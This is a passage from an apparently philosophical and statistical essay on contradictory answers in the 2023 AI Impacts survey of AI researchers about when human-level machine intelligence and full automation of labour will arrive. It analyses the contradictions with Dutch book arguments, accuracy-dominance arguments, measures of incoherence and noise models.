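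The published percentiles show that the difference reaches at least 35 percentage points, and the complete answers could reveal a larger one at a threshold between those published. The fixed-probabilities wording gives the same minimum, since at least 85% of respondents named a date within 50 years for an even chance of HLMI and at most half did so for FAOL. Chance alone is a poor explanation, because with several hundred answers to each question, it would usually shift the difference by no more than about six points.

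This test finds no clear contradiction in another part of the 2023 survey. Some respondents gave the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similar, and others gave the chance that this would happen because humans had failed to control AI. The second scenario is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues report that 51% of those asked about the special case gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the general one. The special case shouldn't have the higher figure, but a difference of four points could easily be chance.

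The 35% figure also depends on what respondents had been thinking about. Before reaching FAOL, they had answered questions about single occupations, some of them very hard to automate. Thinking hard about surgery might have made somebody more doubtful about machines in general, and they might then have lowered their estimate for HLMI too if asked again. That would be a change of mind rather than a pair of conflicting opinions, as when an estate agent values a house at £400,000 and then lowers the figure to £350,000 on remembering the damp in the cellar.

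So at least 35% of respondents would have given conflicting answers depending on which set of questions they received, but this doesn't mean that 35% believed both things at once. Some of them might have noticed the conflict and corrected it if they had seen the two definitions side by side. AI Impacts could check this by asking some people both questions, or by putting the occupation questions before HLMI for a random half of respondents.

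Comparing the two wordings of the retail question avoids most of these difficulties. Everyone considered the same occupation under the same definition, and nobody was told to assume that science continues. The earlier questions were also the same, except that each respondent saw them in the wording used for their retail question. Yet about 85% of the people asked for a year put even odds at 2043 or sooner, compared with about half of those asked for a probability. Anyone answering from a single probability curve would do so under both wordings or neither, so at least 35% of respondents would have given conflicting answers if asked both ways.

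The match with the earlier 35% is a coincidence. The retail result is the better evidence of inconsistency, because it doesn't depend on whether HLMI entails FAOL, on how respondents understood "task", or on what they expected to happen to science. A change of wording that should have made no difference would have changed many respondents' answers.

### Contradictions in one person's answers

Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone, so one person's answers can be checked against each other. If something has a 40% chance of happening within ten years, it must have at least a 40% chance within twenty. Grace and colleagues found 555 sets of answers in 2023 in which the probability fell over time. These came from 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions of this type, or about 7%, and made up 3% of all the sets of answers. The organisers excluded these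 sets as "logically impossible", so the published results leave out some of the most obvious contradictions.

Even these answers may be misunderstandings. The organisers excluded another 117 sets of answers because the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. This suggests that some people were dividing 100% between separate periods. Suppose someone enters 50%, 30% and 20% for 10, 20 and 50 years. These are impossible as answers to the question, but the person may have meant a 50% chance in the first ten years, a 30% chance in the next ten, and a 20% chance in the thirty years after that. In that case, the person's beliefs are coherent but were reported incorrectly.

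InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes a more recent survey that includes a different check. Researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, three universities and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned experts and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and also gave an overall forecast. The three scenarios covered every possibility, so a coherent overall forecast had to fall between the lowest and highest of the other three. For example, it would be incoherent to predict growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios and 5% overall.

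The researchers wrote to experts whose forecasts failed this check or looked odd in other ways. They invited the experts to reconsider, but said they need not change an answer that reflected what they believed. The researchers then removed the forecasts that still failed. This left 64 of 69 economists and 47 of 52 AI experts in the results on growth, but only 261 of 401 members of the public, who had no chance to revise. We can't tell how much of the difference is due to expertise and how much to the invitation to reconsider.

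These people were forecasting the economy rather than the arrival of HLMI, so the failure rates may not carry over to AI researchers. But here each set of conflicting figures came from a single person, and a few experts left theirs unchanged after being invited to review them. The contradictions weren't visible in the group results, which hardly changed when the researchers removed the contradictory answers. The economists' forecast for growth in 2030 under rapid AI progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%.

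### Whether respondents could have seen the connection

The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to prove, and forbid giving a claim a higher credence than anything it entails, even if the person hasn't noticed the entailment. Philosophers call this ideal *logical omniscience*, and nobody comes close to it. For example, someone who gives a one in ten chance that the billionth digit of pi is a 7 has broken these laws, because mathematics already fixes the digit and the only permissible credences are 0 and 1. But it would be odd to call that person irrational for not having worked out the digit.

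Ian Hacking tried to relax the ideal in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He proposed judging people by what they know instead of by everything that logic implies, so that something counts as possible for a person if they don't know it to be false. A researcher who has not realised that HLMI entails FAOL can therefore treat "HLMI without FAOL" as possible and give it some credence.

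Hacking's approach could excuse researchers for missing the entailment, but it would not make their two credences part of a single considered view of the future. As shown above, credences of 0.30 in HLMI and 0.02 in FAOL imply a credence of at least 0.28 in HLMI without FAOL, if the person's credences otherwise add up properly. It is hard to believe that many researchers have thought about machines that can do every task but not every job, and judged them that likely. A researcher who never compared the two milestones probably has no view about the combination.

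The entailment between HLMI and FAOL is also much easier to work out than a distant digit of pi, since it takes only a minute's thought about what a surgeon does all day. But AI Impacts showed each respondent only one of the two definitions, so they had no reason to compare them, and failing to do so is not much of a fault.

David Chalmers discusses a related problem in *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* (2011). Hesperus and Phosphorus are the ancient Greek names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Someone who doesn't know this can reasonably be confident that Hesperus is visible tonight and doubt that Phosphorus is. Both credences are about the same planet, but the person thinks of it in two ways. Chalmers argues that credences must therefore be directed at something more fine-grained than the objects and properties they are about.

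If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, a researcher could still have two credences about it, one under the description "every task" and one under "all occupations". "Every task" might bring to mind recent successes by AI systems, while "all occupations" might bring to mind the work done on a hospital ward. Some philosophers go further and treat a mind as several separate systems of belief, each of which may be coherent by itself.

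The comparison with Venus is imperfect, because people had to observe the sky to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Seeing the link between tasks and occupations requires no new observations, unless the respondent had one of the unusual readings of "task" or "occupation" in mind. Thinking under two descriptions can explain how a researcher came to have both credences, but it gives them no reason to keep both after someone has pointed out the connection.

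The retail question requires even less reasoning. A respondent who gives 2040 as the year by which automation has a 50% chance only has to see that the chance by 2043 must be at least as high, because 2043 is later. Very few AI researchers would dispute this if asked, so ignorance of the logic is a poor explanation for the conflict between the two wordings.

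## What Dutch books and accuracy arguments prove

Suppose one person holds both of the longest-range median opinions from the 2023 survey, a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of FAOL within 50. Suppose this person also agrees that HLMI would bring FAOL with it, and makes the same assumptions about wars and collapses in both answers. Neither disruption nor the meaning of "task" can then justify the difference, so the two credences are incoherent. Philosophers have two main arguments that incoherence is a fault: the Dutch book argument, which is about losing money, and the accuracy argument, which is about being further from the truth than necessary.

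### A sure loss from two tickets

A bookmaker sells tickets that pay $1 if HLMI arrives within 40 years. With a credence of 0.5, the person thinks $0.50 is a fair price and buys one. The bookmaker also wants a ticket that pays $1 if FAOL arrives within 50 years. With a credence of 0.1, the person thinks $0.10 is fair and sells one. HLMI within 40 years guarantees FAOL within 50, so only three outcomes are possible:

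| Outcome | HLMI ticket, bought for $0.50 | FAOL ticket, sold for $0.10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 40 years, and so FAOL within 50 | +$0.50 | −$0.90 | −$0.40 |
| FAOL within 50 years, but no HLMI within 40 | −$0.50 | −$0.90 | −$1.40 |
| Neither | −$0.50 | +$0.10 | −$0.40 |

The person loses at least 40 cents, the difference between the two prices. If HLMI arrives, the dollar they win on one ticket pays the dollar they owe on the other. The bookmaker can arrange these bets without any opinion about AI.

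The Dutch book theorem generalises the example. It concerns *betting quotients*, the fair prices per dollar of payout that the betting account treats as credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the theorem is that if someone's betting quotients break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to one side. There are three such laws:

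- No probability is negative.
- A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a probability of 1.
- If two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The bets that make up a Dutch book depend on which law of probability someone violates. For example, someone who thinks $0.90 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if "it will rain or it won't" is true will sell the ticket at that price and lose $0.10 whatever the weather.

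The rule that FAOL must be at least as probable as HLMI follows from these laws. FAOL within 50 years can come about either with HLMI within 40 years or without it, so

P(FAOL) = P(HLMI) + P(FAOL without HLMI).

If P(FAOL) is 0.1 and P(HLMI) is 0.5, the last term has to be −0.4, which is impossible.

The link between HLMI and FAOL depends on what "task" and "occupation" mean, so propositional logic can't capture it. If the laws required certainty only about tautologies, a person could price HLMI above FAOL without breaking any law and still lose money in every outcome. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case, a bet against the claim that nothing is both red and green all over. One remedy is to extend the second law to all necessary truths, including those that depend on the meanings of words.

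A sure loss is a good objection to incoherence only if coherent people can avoid one. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that if betting quotients obey the probability laws, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. When a coherent person weights the possible results of a fair bet by their own probabilities, the average is zero. A package of fair bets must therefore also average zero, but a package that lost money in every outcome would have a negative average.

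For example, suppose the person had credences of 0.3 in HLMI and 0.4 in FAOL, and made the same two trades at those prices. They would gain $0.10 if both milestones arrived or neither did, and lose $0.90 if FAOL arrived without HLMI. They give the losing outcome a probability of 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.1, so their average result is 0.9 × $0.10 − 0.1 × $0.90, which is zero.

### From a sure loss to irrationality

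To get from these theorems to a conclusion about what people should believe, the traditional argument adds two premises:

1. A person should be willing to buy or sell a ticket on any claim at the price that matches their credence.
2. If their credences are incoherent, some set of these trades is certain to lose money. If their credences are coherent, no such set exists.
3. It is irrational to leave oneself open to a sure loss that one could have avoided.
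4. So credences ought to be coherent.

The second premise is mathematical, and the other two are much easier to doubt. A survey answer is not an offer to bet. AI Impacts paid its respondents $50 whatever they wrote, and nobody sold them bets based on their answers. A person who is sure of never meeting a bookmaker who could exploit their incoherence has no obvious financial reason to be coherent.

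A person could also accept either trade alone but refuse the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. They might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because losing both would leave them without the bus fare. Our imagined forecaster could similarly work out that the two trades together would lose 40 cents, and refuse to make both.

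Alan Hájek raised a different objection in *Arguments For—or Against—Probabilism?* (2008). If the bookmaker instead buys the HLMI ticket from the person for $0.50 and sells them the FAOL ticket for $0.10, the person is certain to *gain* at least $0.40. Hájek called such a set of bets a "Czech book". If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to be incoherent.

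Hájek also proposed repairing the argument by supposing that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. The coherent person with credences of 0.3 and 0.4 would then sell an HLMI ticket for $0.50 and buy a FAOL ticket for $0.10, collecting the same sure gain. So incoherence brings no gains that a coherent person would have to turn down, but it leads people to accept bets that guarantee a loss. This restores the contrast between coherent and incoherent people, though it doesn't show that anyone will offer the losing bets.

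### What the book reveals

Many defenders of the argument reply that a Dutch book matters because it exposes a conflict in how the person values things, not because of the loss itself. Ramsey wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered", which he thought absurd.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, defends a version of this reply. On Armendt's view, a person open to a Dutch book values the same option in conflicting ways, a fault Armendt calls "divided-mind" inconsistency. For example, a FAOL ticket pays in every outcome where an HLMI ticket pays, and also when FAOL arrives without HLMI, so it is worth the same as an HLMI ticket plus a ticket on "FAOL without HLMI". Yet our forecaster values the FAOL ticket at $0.10 and the equivalent bundle at no less than $0.50, the price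 they would pay for the HLMI ticket alone.

The two wordings of the HLMI question give an even plainer example, because it doesn't depend on one outcome entailing another. The median answers for HLMI within twenty years were 30% under one wording and 50% under the other. Someone who gave both answers would value the same ticket, which pays $1 if HLMI arrives in that time, at both $0.30 and $0.50. A bookmaker could buy the ticket from them for $0.30, sell it back for $0.50, and keep the 20 cents.

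Someone can be incoherent without having a divided mind in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who isn't fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem because they don't know that it has been proved. Like someone who hasn't worked out a distant digit of pi, they break the laws of probability, but they needn't have two opinions about anything. Armendt's account also assumes that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, which the person with the bus fare would deny. That assumption is usually safe for bets of a dollar or less.

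Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, objects to locating the fault in people's preferences at all. If a being with no preferences, like the Zen monk, thought that P was more likely than "P or Q", something would still be wrong with its beliefs. Christensen also thinks it is a mistake to define beliefs by the preferences they normally produce. Anyone who takes incoherence seriously has to admit that a person can be confident of P without being as confident of "P or Q". It would be odd to admit that and then insist that the same person must have the matching attitude to bets.

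On Christensen's alternative, credences *sanction* certain odds as fair. A credence of two thirds justifies regarding a bet at 2:1 as fair, other things being equal, even for someone who hates gambling and would never take the bet. If a single set of credences justifies odds at which a set of bets is certain to lose money, and anyone can work this out without learning anything about the world, then the credences are defective. Christensen says this argument is far from conclusive, and offers it as intuitive support for treating the laws of probability as the counterpart of logical consistency.

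The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this removes money from the argument. Beliefs justify a bet only in combination with what the person values, so the defect might lie in the combination rather than in the beliefs. It also reports Brian Hedden's objection that the usual way of working out whether a bet is fair already assumes that credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1, which is part of what the argument is meant to establish. This is a serious problem for a general defence of the laws of probability, but it does little to defend our forecaster. They could have credences of 0.5 in HLMI and 0.5 in its denial, and 0.1 in FAOL and 0.9 in its denial, so that each pair adds up to 1, and still be incoherent.

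The surviving conclusion is only that people who use incoherent credences to value options in the standard way will approve, one at a time, options that together defeat their own purposes. The encyclopedia calls this an evaluative defect and stresses that having one need not be irrational, particularly when it comes from missing some complex logical truth.

### Profiting from two people

A bookmaker can also make a guaranteed profit from people who are each coherent, as long as they disagree. Suppose an optimist has credences of 0.5 in HLMI and 0.6 in FAOL, while a sceptic has credences of 0.05 and 0.1. The bookmaker sells an HLMI ticket to the optimist for $0.50 and buys a FAOL ticket from the sceptic for $0.10. These are the same trades as before, so the bookmaker makes at least 40 cents.

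But neither customer faced a certain loss. If both milestones arrive, the optimist wins and the sceptic loses, and the reverse happens if neither arrives. The bookmaker profits from the difference between their opinions, as a dealer might by buying a vase from someone who thinks it ugly and selling it to someone who loves it.

A bookmaker who traded with AI Impacts' two groups of respondents at each group's median prices would likewise make money without proving that any respondent was incoherent. The argument that individual respondents are incoherent relies instead on their random assignment to the two groups.

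A committee that bets its own money is a single bettor, and its prices can be incoherent even if each of its advisers is coherent. If a research council took its HLMI price from optimists and its FAOL price from sceptics, and bet at both prices, it would lose whatever happened.

### Being less accurate than necessary

The Dutch book argument appeals to bets, and it seems odd to have to explain a fault in someone's beliefs in terms of money. For this reason Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), considers the argument unsuitable as an "epistemic" justification, one that appeals only to the aim of believing what is true. Joyce's own argument starts from accuracy and builds on a theorem of de Finetti's about squared error, a standard way of scoring forecasts.

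The squared error of a credence is the square of the difference between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.5 in HLMI has an error of 0.25 whether or not HLMI arrives. A credence of 0.1 in FAOL has an error of 0.01 if FAOL fails to arrive and 0.81 if it does. The total for a set of credences is the sum of their errors, and lower is better.

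Here are the totals for our forecaster, next to those for someone with a credence of 0.3 in both milestones:

| Outcome | HLMI 0.5, FAOL 0.1 | HLMI 0.3, FAOL 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 40 years, and so FAOL within 50 | 0.5² + 0.9² = 1.06 | 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 |
| FAOL within 50 years, but no HLMI within 40 | 0.5² + 0.9² = 1.06 | 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 |
| Neither | 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26 | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 |

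The forecaster does worse in every row, so the credences of 0.3 and 0.3 dominate those of 0.5 and 0.1. Philosophers call this *accuracy dominance*. The forecaster can know it without waiting fifty years to see what machines can do.

A square diagram helps explain why this always happens. The horizontal axis is the credence in HLMI, and the vertical axis is the credence in FAOL. A pair of credences is coherent if FAOL is at least as probable as HLMI, so the coherent pairs fill the triangle on and above the diagonal. The triangle's corners represent the three possible outcomes: (0, 0) if neither milestone arrives, (0, 1) if only FAOL does, and (1, 1) if both do. The total squared error of any pair is the square of its distance from the corner for the actual outcome.

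Our forecaster is at (0.5, 0.1), outside the triangle, and the nearest point of the triangle is (0.3, 0.3). Moving from a point outside a triangle to the nearest point of the triangle shortens the distance to all three corners, so the move reduces the error whichever outcome occurs. The same reasoning works for any number of claims, with a higher-dimensional shape in place of the triangle.

Like the Dutch book argument, the accuracy argument needs a converse showing that coherent credences aren't dominated. Otherwise, dominance would be no objection to incoherence. Hájek made this point in 2008 as well. The converse holds for squared error, because coherent people expect their own credences to have a lower squared error than any alternative, and they couldn't expect that if some alternative did better in every outcome.

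Other measures of error fail the test. Suppose exactly one of three scenarios for AI will happen, and someone gives each a credence of one third. If error is the unsquared gap between each credence and the truth (1 for the scenario that happens, 0 for the others), their total error is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 4/3. Someone who gave all three scenarios a credence of 0 would have a total error of only 1, whichever scenario came true. By that measure, being certain that none of the scenarios will happen is more accurate than a coherent, even-handed opinion. Most people would conclude that unsquared error is a bad measure of accuracy, but the choice of squared error needs a better justification than that it favors coherence. Joyce tries to provide one with a short list of conditions that any reasonable measure should meet, and much of the later debate has been about whether those conditions assume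 more than they seem to.

### Degrees of incoherence

As presented so far, both arguments only divide people into coherent and incoherent. That division isn't very useful, because nearly everyone is incoherent about something. Someone who gives HLMI 50% and FAOL 49% is also incoherent, but has made a much smaller mistake than our forecaster.

In a series of papers from 2000 to 2003, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measured incoherence by the sure loss a bookmaker can impose. Doubling all the bets doubles this loss, so they divided it by the size of the bets, which can be measured in several ways. One is the most our forecaster could lose on the two tickets, taken separately, which is $0.50 on HLMI and $0.90 on FAOL, or $1.40 altogether. The sure loss of $0.40 is 29% of that. Another is the most the bookmaker could lose, which is $0.50 on HLMI and $0.10 on FAOL, or $0.60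 altogether. The sure loss is 67% of that. For the person with credences of 50% and 49%, both figures are about 1%.

We can also measure incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent credences. Our forecaster would have to move each credence by 0.2 to reach 0.3 and 0.3. Someone with the twenty-year medians, 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, would have to move each by only 0.14. The twenty-year answers therefore count as less incoherent, although they make HLMI fifteen times as likely as FAOL and the longer-range answers make it only five times as likely. The betting measures give the same ranking. A reader who finds the twenty-year answers more absurd is probably thinking in ratios, which none of these measures reflect.

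Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that coherence is an ideal people can approximate, and that getting closer is worthwhile even for those who will never reach it. Glauber De Bona and Staffel had already extended the accuracy argument in this direction in *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018). Suppose our forecaster moves only halfway to 0.3 and 0.3, stopping at 0.4 for HLMI and 0.2 for FAOL. These credences are still incoherent, but the sure loss falls from $0.40 to $0.20. Accuracy also improves in all three outcomes, with the squared errors falling from 1.06, 1.06 and 0.26 to 1.00, 0.80 and 0.20.

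However, reducing incoherence is certain to improve accuracy only when the credences move in the right direction. If the forecaster left HLMI at 0.5 and raised FAOL to 0.2, the sure loss would also shrink, to $0.30. But if neither milestone arrived, the squared error would be 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, which is worse than the original 0.26.

### Which answer to change

The accuracy table shows that our forecaster's credences can be improved on, but it gives no reason to believe that HLMI and FAOL each have a 30% chance. Any shared credence between about 0.27 and 0.36 also beats our forecaster in all three outcomes, and so do some pairs in which FAOL is slightly more likely than HLMI. 0.3 stands out only because it is halfway between 0.5 and 0.1. If errors about FAOL counted double, the nearest coherent pair would be about 0.23 and 0.23. Neither calculation uses any information about AI.

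Suppose instead that one of the original answers was right. Perhaps the forecaster knows a lot about HLMI, and got FAOL wrong by thinking about surgeons. They should then keep 0.5 and raise FAOL to match. Or perhaps thinking about surgeons was exactly what they should have done for HLMI too, and they should lower it to 0.1. The squared errors for both repairs are:

| Outcome | Original: 0.5 and 0.1 | Raise FAOL: 0.5 and 0.5 | Lower HLMI: 0.1 and 0.1 |
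|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 40 years, and so FAOL within 50 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| FAOL within 50 years, but no HLMI within 40 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Neither | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Neither repair dominates the original. Raising FAOL to 0.5 makes the answers less accurate if neither milestone arrives, and lowering HLMI to 0.1 makes them less accurate if both do. Which repair is better depends on what will happen, so choosing between them requires evidence about AI. The Dutch book doesn't settle the choice either, because it disappears if the two prices meet at $0.50, at $0.10 or anywhere in between. The two answers are incoherent together, but logic alone can't show which one is at fault.

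The arguments also don't show that an incoherent person lacks credences. On the betting account, conflicting prices are conflicting credences, and the Dutch book works because the forecaster would trade at both prices. But the book would work just as well against a shopkeeper who priced the tickets by rolling dice, and anyone can calculate the squared error of numbers that nobody believes. A sure loss is therefore compatible both with two definite credences that conflict and with two numbers that express no settled opinion. The arguments do exclude one possibility, that both answers are exact reports of a single coherent state of belief.

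### Whether coherent people are more accurate

The accuracy argument doesn't justify ignoring survey respondents who contradict themselves. Ignoring them would make sense if they tended to be bad forecasters, but the argument compares a person's credences with others the same person could have had, not with somebody else's.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), illustrate the difference between coherence and accuracy with two people. The first is 99% confident that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% confident that it does. These credences are coherent, because they add up to 100%, but they are badly wrong. The second is 99.9% confident that HIV causes AIDS and 1% confident that it doesn't. These credences are incoherent, because they add up to 100.9%, but they are far closer to the truth. By the accuracy argument, some coherent pair, such as 99.45% and 0.55%, would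 be more accurate than the second person's whether or not HIV causes AIDS. The improvement would be too small to matter to anyone choosing a doctor.

Whether coherent people are more accurate is an empirical question. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) investigated it in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, their interviewer approached men who looked at least 40 and asked them questions about prostate cancer. Of the 133 respondents, 123 were economists.

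To measure accuracy, the interviewer asked for the chance that an American man will be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime, and the chance that he will die of it. Published estimates are 17.7% and 2.8%. To test consistency, the interviewer then told respondents that about 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive on a first PSA test, a common blood test for the disease, and that about 2.5% of these men have the cancer. Respondents estimated the chance that a man who tests positive has the cancer, and the chance that a man with the cancer tests positive.

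A respondent could know nothing about PSA tests and still answer these last two questions consistently. Both probabilities depend on the share of men who have cancer and also test positive. Dividing that share by 5% gives the chance of cancer after a positive test, and dividing it by 2.5% gives the chance of a positive test for a man with cancer. So

P(cancer given a positive test) / P(positive test given cancer) = 2.5% / 5% = 1/2.

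Answers of 20% and 40% are consistent, as are 45% and 90%. For each respondent, Berg and colleagues measured on a logarithmic scale how far the ratio of the two answers was from one half and how far the lifetime estimates were from the published ones.

Inconsistency and inaccuracy were practically unrelated, with a correlation of −0.042 among the 125 people with usable answers. The 24 who were perfectly consistent had an average inaccuracy of 1.26, compared with 0.90 for everyone else, so their estimates were typically off by a factor of about 3.5 rather than 2.5. That difference could be chance. But the most consistent quarter of the sample also had a higher average inaccuracy than the least consistent quarter (1.26 versus 0.77), and the two least accurate people were both perfectly consistent. Another 45 respondents made gross logical errors, such as putting the chance of cancer after a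 positive test above 50% when the figures they had just heard ruled that out. They estimated lifetime risk more accurately than the others did.

Berg and colleagues calculate that a survey of this size would have had about a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of one third, so it probably didn't miss a strong relationship, though it could easily have missed a weak one. The researchers deliberately used different questions to measure consistency and accuracy, so that neither score would affect the other. But getting the ratio right takes skill with conditional probabilities, while knowing how many men die of prostate cancer takes medical knowledge, and there is no strong reason to expect economists who have one to have the other. A test that scored the same forecasts for both consistency and accuracy would be more relevant to AI timelines.

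When Arkes and colleagues wrote their review, this was the only study they knew of that compared coherence with the validity of people's beliefs about a decision that matters. They also looked for other evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles on people with circular preferences, who in theory would keep paying to swap one option for another, but none described this happening to anyone. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, only four tested whether anyone exploited the reversal to the person's disadvantage. A request to roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list produced ten suggestions, only one of which they thought was new and worth a closer look. They emphasise that this lack of evidence doesn't show that incoherence is harmless, since researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to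 measure.

In the four studies that exploited people's preference reversals, participants soon learned to avoid them. In one study, the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of losing money, and was below 5% after the ninth. Those participants got quick, painful feedback about simple gambles. AI researchers get no such feedback, because no bookmaker trades on their answers and the milestones may be decades away. They can therefore contradict themselves for years without losing money or learning which answers to give up.

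## Answers as noisy reports of a definite credence

On the most charitable reading of the survey, every respondent has definite, coherent credences, with FAOL at least as probable as HLMI, and the contradictions arise only when they report them. People misjudge their own confidence, round it, or let the wording sway them in one direction. Contradictory answers therefore don't prove that a respondent's credences are contradictory, just as a bathroom scale that shows 70 kg and then 72 kg a minute later doesn't prove that its owner's weight has changed.

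The Dutch book and accuracy arguments do not rule out this reading, but it depends on a claim about errors. We can test that claim by asking what kind of error would turn coherent credences into the answers AI Impacts received.

### Measuring a belief

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compared a person estimating probabilities to a surveyor. A surveyor's measurements of angles and distances never quite obey the laws of geometry, so the surveyor treats them as inexact and uses geometry to estimate the true distances. Lindley and colleagues likewise treat stated probabilities as inexact measurements and use the laws of probability to correct them. In their first example, one of them had estimated the probabilities of another's possible causes of death, giving 33% to heart failure, 27% to cancer, 23% to other diseases and 12% to unnatural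 causes, which adds up to only 95%.

Their model separates what a person states, *q*, from the coherent credence behind it, π. They express both as log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], a scale on which a probability of one half is 0 and certainty is infinitely far away. In the simplest version,

*q* = π + *e*, where *e* is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The error *e* is as likely to be positive as negative, and σ is its typical size. An observer can use the statement in two ways. In the *internal* approach, the observer estimates the speaker's own credence:

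P(π | *q*) ∝ P(*q* | π) × P(π),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(π) is how plausible each credence was before the person spoke. In the *external* approach, the observer treats the statement as evidence about the event itself, A:

P(A | *q*) ∝ P(*q* | A) × P(A).

Only the internal approach concerns what the answers express, and the external approach can give a different result. In one example, a weather forecaster states a 67% chance of rain. The internal approach puts the forecaster's true credence at 66%. Under the external approach, the observer's own probability of rain rises to 75%, because the observer expects this forecaster to be rather cautious.

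The example also assumes σ = 0.5, which allows for sizeable errors, since a person with a credence of 50% might state anything from 27% to 73%. The forecaster in question gives HLMI 50% within 40 years and FAOL 10% within 50. Among coherent credences, equal ones require the least error to produce these answers. Even then, independent errors of this size would put the FAOL answer this far below the HLMI answer only about once in a thousand times. If σ were 1, it would happen about 6% of the time, but a person with a credence of 50% might then state anything from 12% to 88%.

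The internal approach would still give this forecaster credences of 25% for both milestones, the coherent pair closest to the answers on the log-odds scale. But it would also produce coherent credences from the numbers on a pair of dice, because it assumes that a coherent π exists. Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that it is odd to allow incoherent answers while assuming something coherent behind them. They reply that it is reasonable to imagine a person who could find and fix the inconsistencies in a more reflective mood. That is plausible for the causes of death, where the total was only five points short, but less plausible here, where the repair would more than double one answer and halve the other.

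### What random error does to an average

One forecaster might just have been unlucky, but several hundred can't all be unlucky in the same direction, so averages are a better test, provided we know how random error affects them. Random error can shift an average because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which leaves more room for error on one side than on the other.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, worked out the effect with a simple model of memory. A person estimates the probability of rain by counting remembered days, but misreads each memory with some small probability *d*, taking a dry day for a wet one or the reverse. Suppose that 20 of 100 remembered days were wet and *d* is 0.1. On average, the person correctly counts 18 of the wet days and mistakenly counts 8 of the 80 dry ones, which makes 26 and an estimate of 26%. In general, if the true proportion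 is *p*,

average estimate = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*d* = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*.

If *d* is below one half, this average lies between *p* and 0.5. Random misreading therefore pulls answers towards 0.5 on average, which fits the long-standing finding that people avoid extreme probabilities.

The model also explains how someone who reasons correctly can sometimes give incoherent answers. If two claims have nearly the same probability, chance misreadings can put them in the wrong order, and if the probabilities are equal, this can happen up to half the time. But Costello and Watts also predict that some combinations of answers will obey the laws of probability on average, because the errors cancel. One of these is

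P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

In their experiments, people's estimates of the four probabilities were each biased, but the whole expression averaged close to zero. This is good evidence that noise can make a basically coherent reasoner look incoherent.

The 2023 survey gives a different result. In Adamczewski's figures for the fixed-years wording, the mean answer was 54.6% for HLMI within 40 years and 24.7% for FAOL within 50. We can recover the average credence behind each by solving the formula for *p*:

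*p* = (average answer − *d*) / (1 − 2*d*).

| Noise rate *d* | Credence in HLMI | Credence in FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.6% | 24.7% | 29.9 points |
| 0.06 | 55.2% | 21.2% | 34.0 points |
| 0.20 | 57.7% | 7.8% | 49.9 points |

Since noise pulls answers towards 50%, the average credence in HLMI must have been at least 54.6% and the average credence in FAOL at most 24.7%. Removing the noise therefore makes the conflict worse. This is true even if the two questions have different noise rates, because each bound holds for any rate below one half.

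The middle row probably shows the most that this kind of noise could contribute. Under the model, the mean answer can't be lower than *d*, because even someone certain that an event wouldn't happen would misread that proportion of cases. The mean answer for FAOL within ten years was 6.0%, so *d* can't be more than about 0.06, unless people are noisier about some dates than others.

Chance differences between the two groups of respondents don't explain the thirty-point gap either. About half of the 1,714 HLMI respondents and half of the 774 FAOL respondents answered in this wording, so the difference between the two means has a standard error of at most three points.

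The formula assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy. If the people who doubt HLMI gave much noisier answers than those who expect it, the noise would raise the doubters' answers and the average would overstate the group's credence. But for noise to make the FAOL average too low, it would have to be concentrated among the people most confident of FAOL. Random assignment gave both questions much the same mix of people, so it is hard to see why the noise would be concentrated among doubters for HLMI and believers for FAOL.

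The complexity of FAOL, which is a claim about every occupation at once, doesn't explain why the answers are so low either. In a later version of the model, Costello and Watts allowed for more noise in judgements about combinations of events, but more noise would pull the FAOL answers further up towards 50%.

### Imagining a few futures

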